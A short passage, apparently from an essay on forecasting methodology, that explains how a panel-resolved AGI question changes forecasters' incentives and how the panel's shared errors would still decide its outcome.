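The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question about AGI avoids much of the problem, because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. In the example above, "rapid" would win a majority only if progress really was rapid, so the same person would answer with their actual belief, 23%. But the panel would still decide the outcome. If most of its members shared a mistaken view of what AI could do, the question would be resolved according to that view, and the forecasters who had predicted it would get the best scores.
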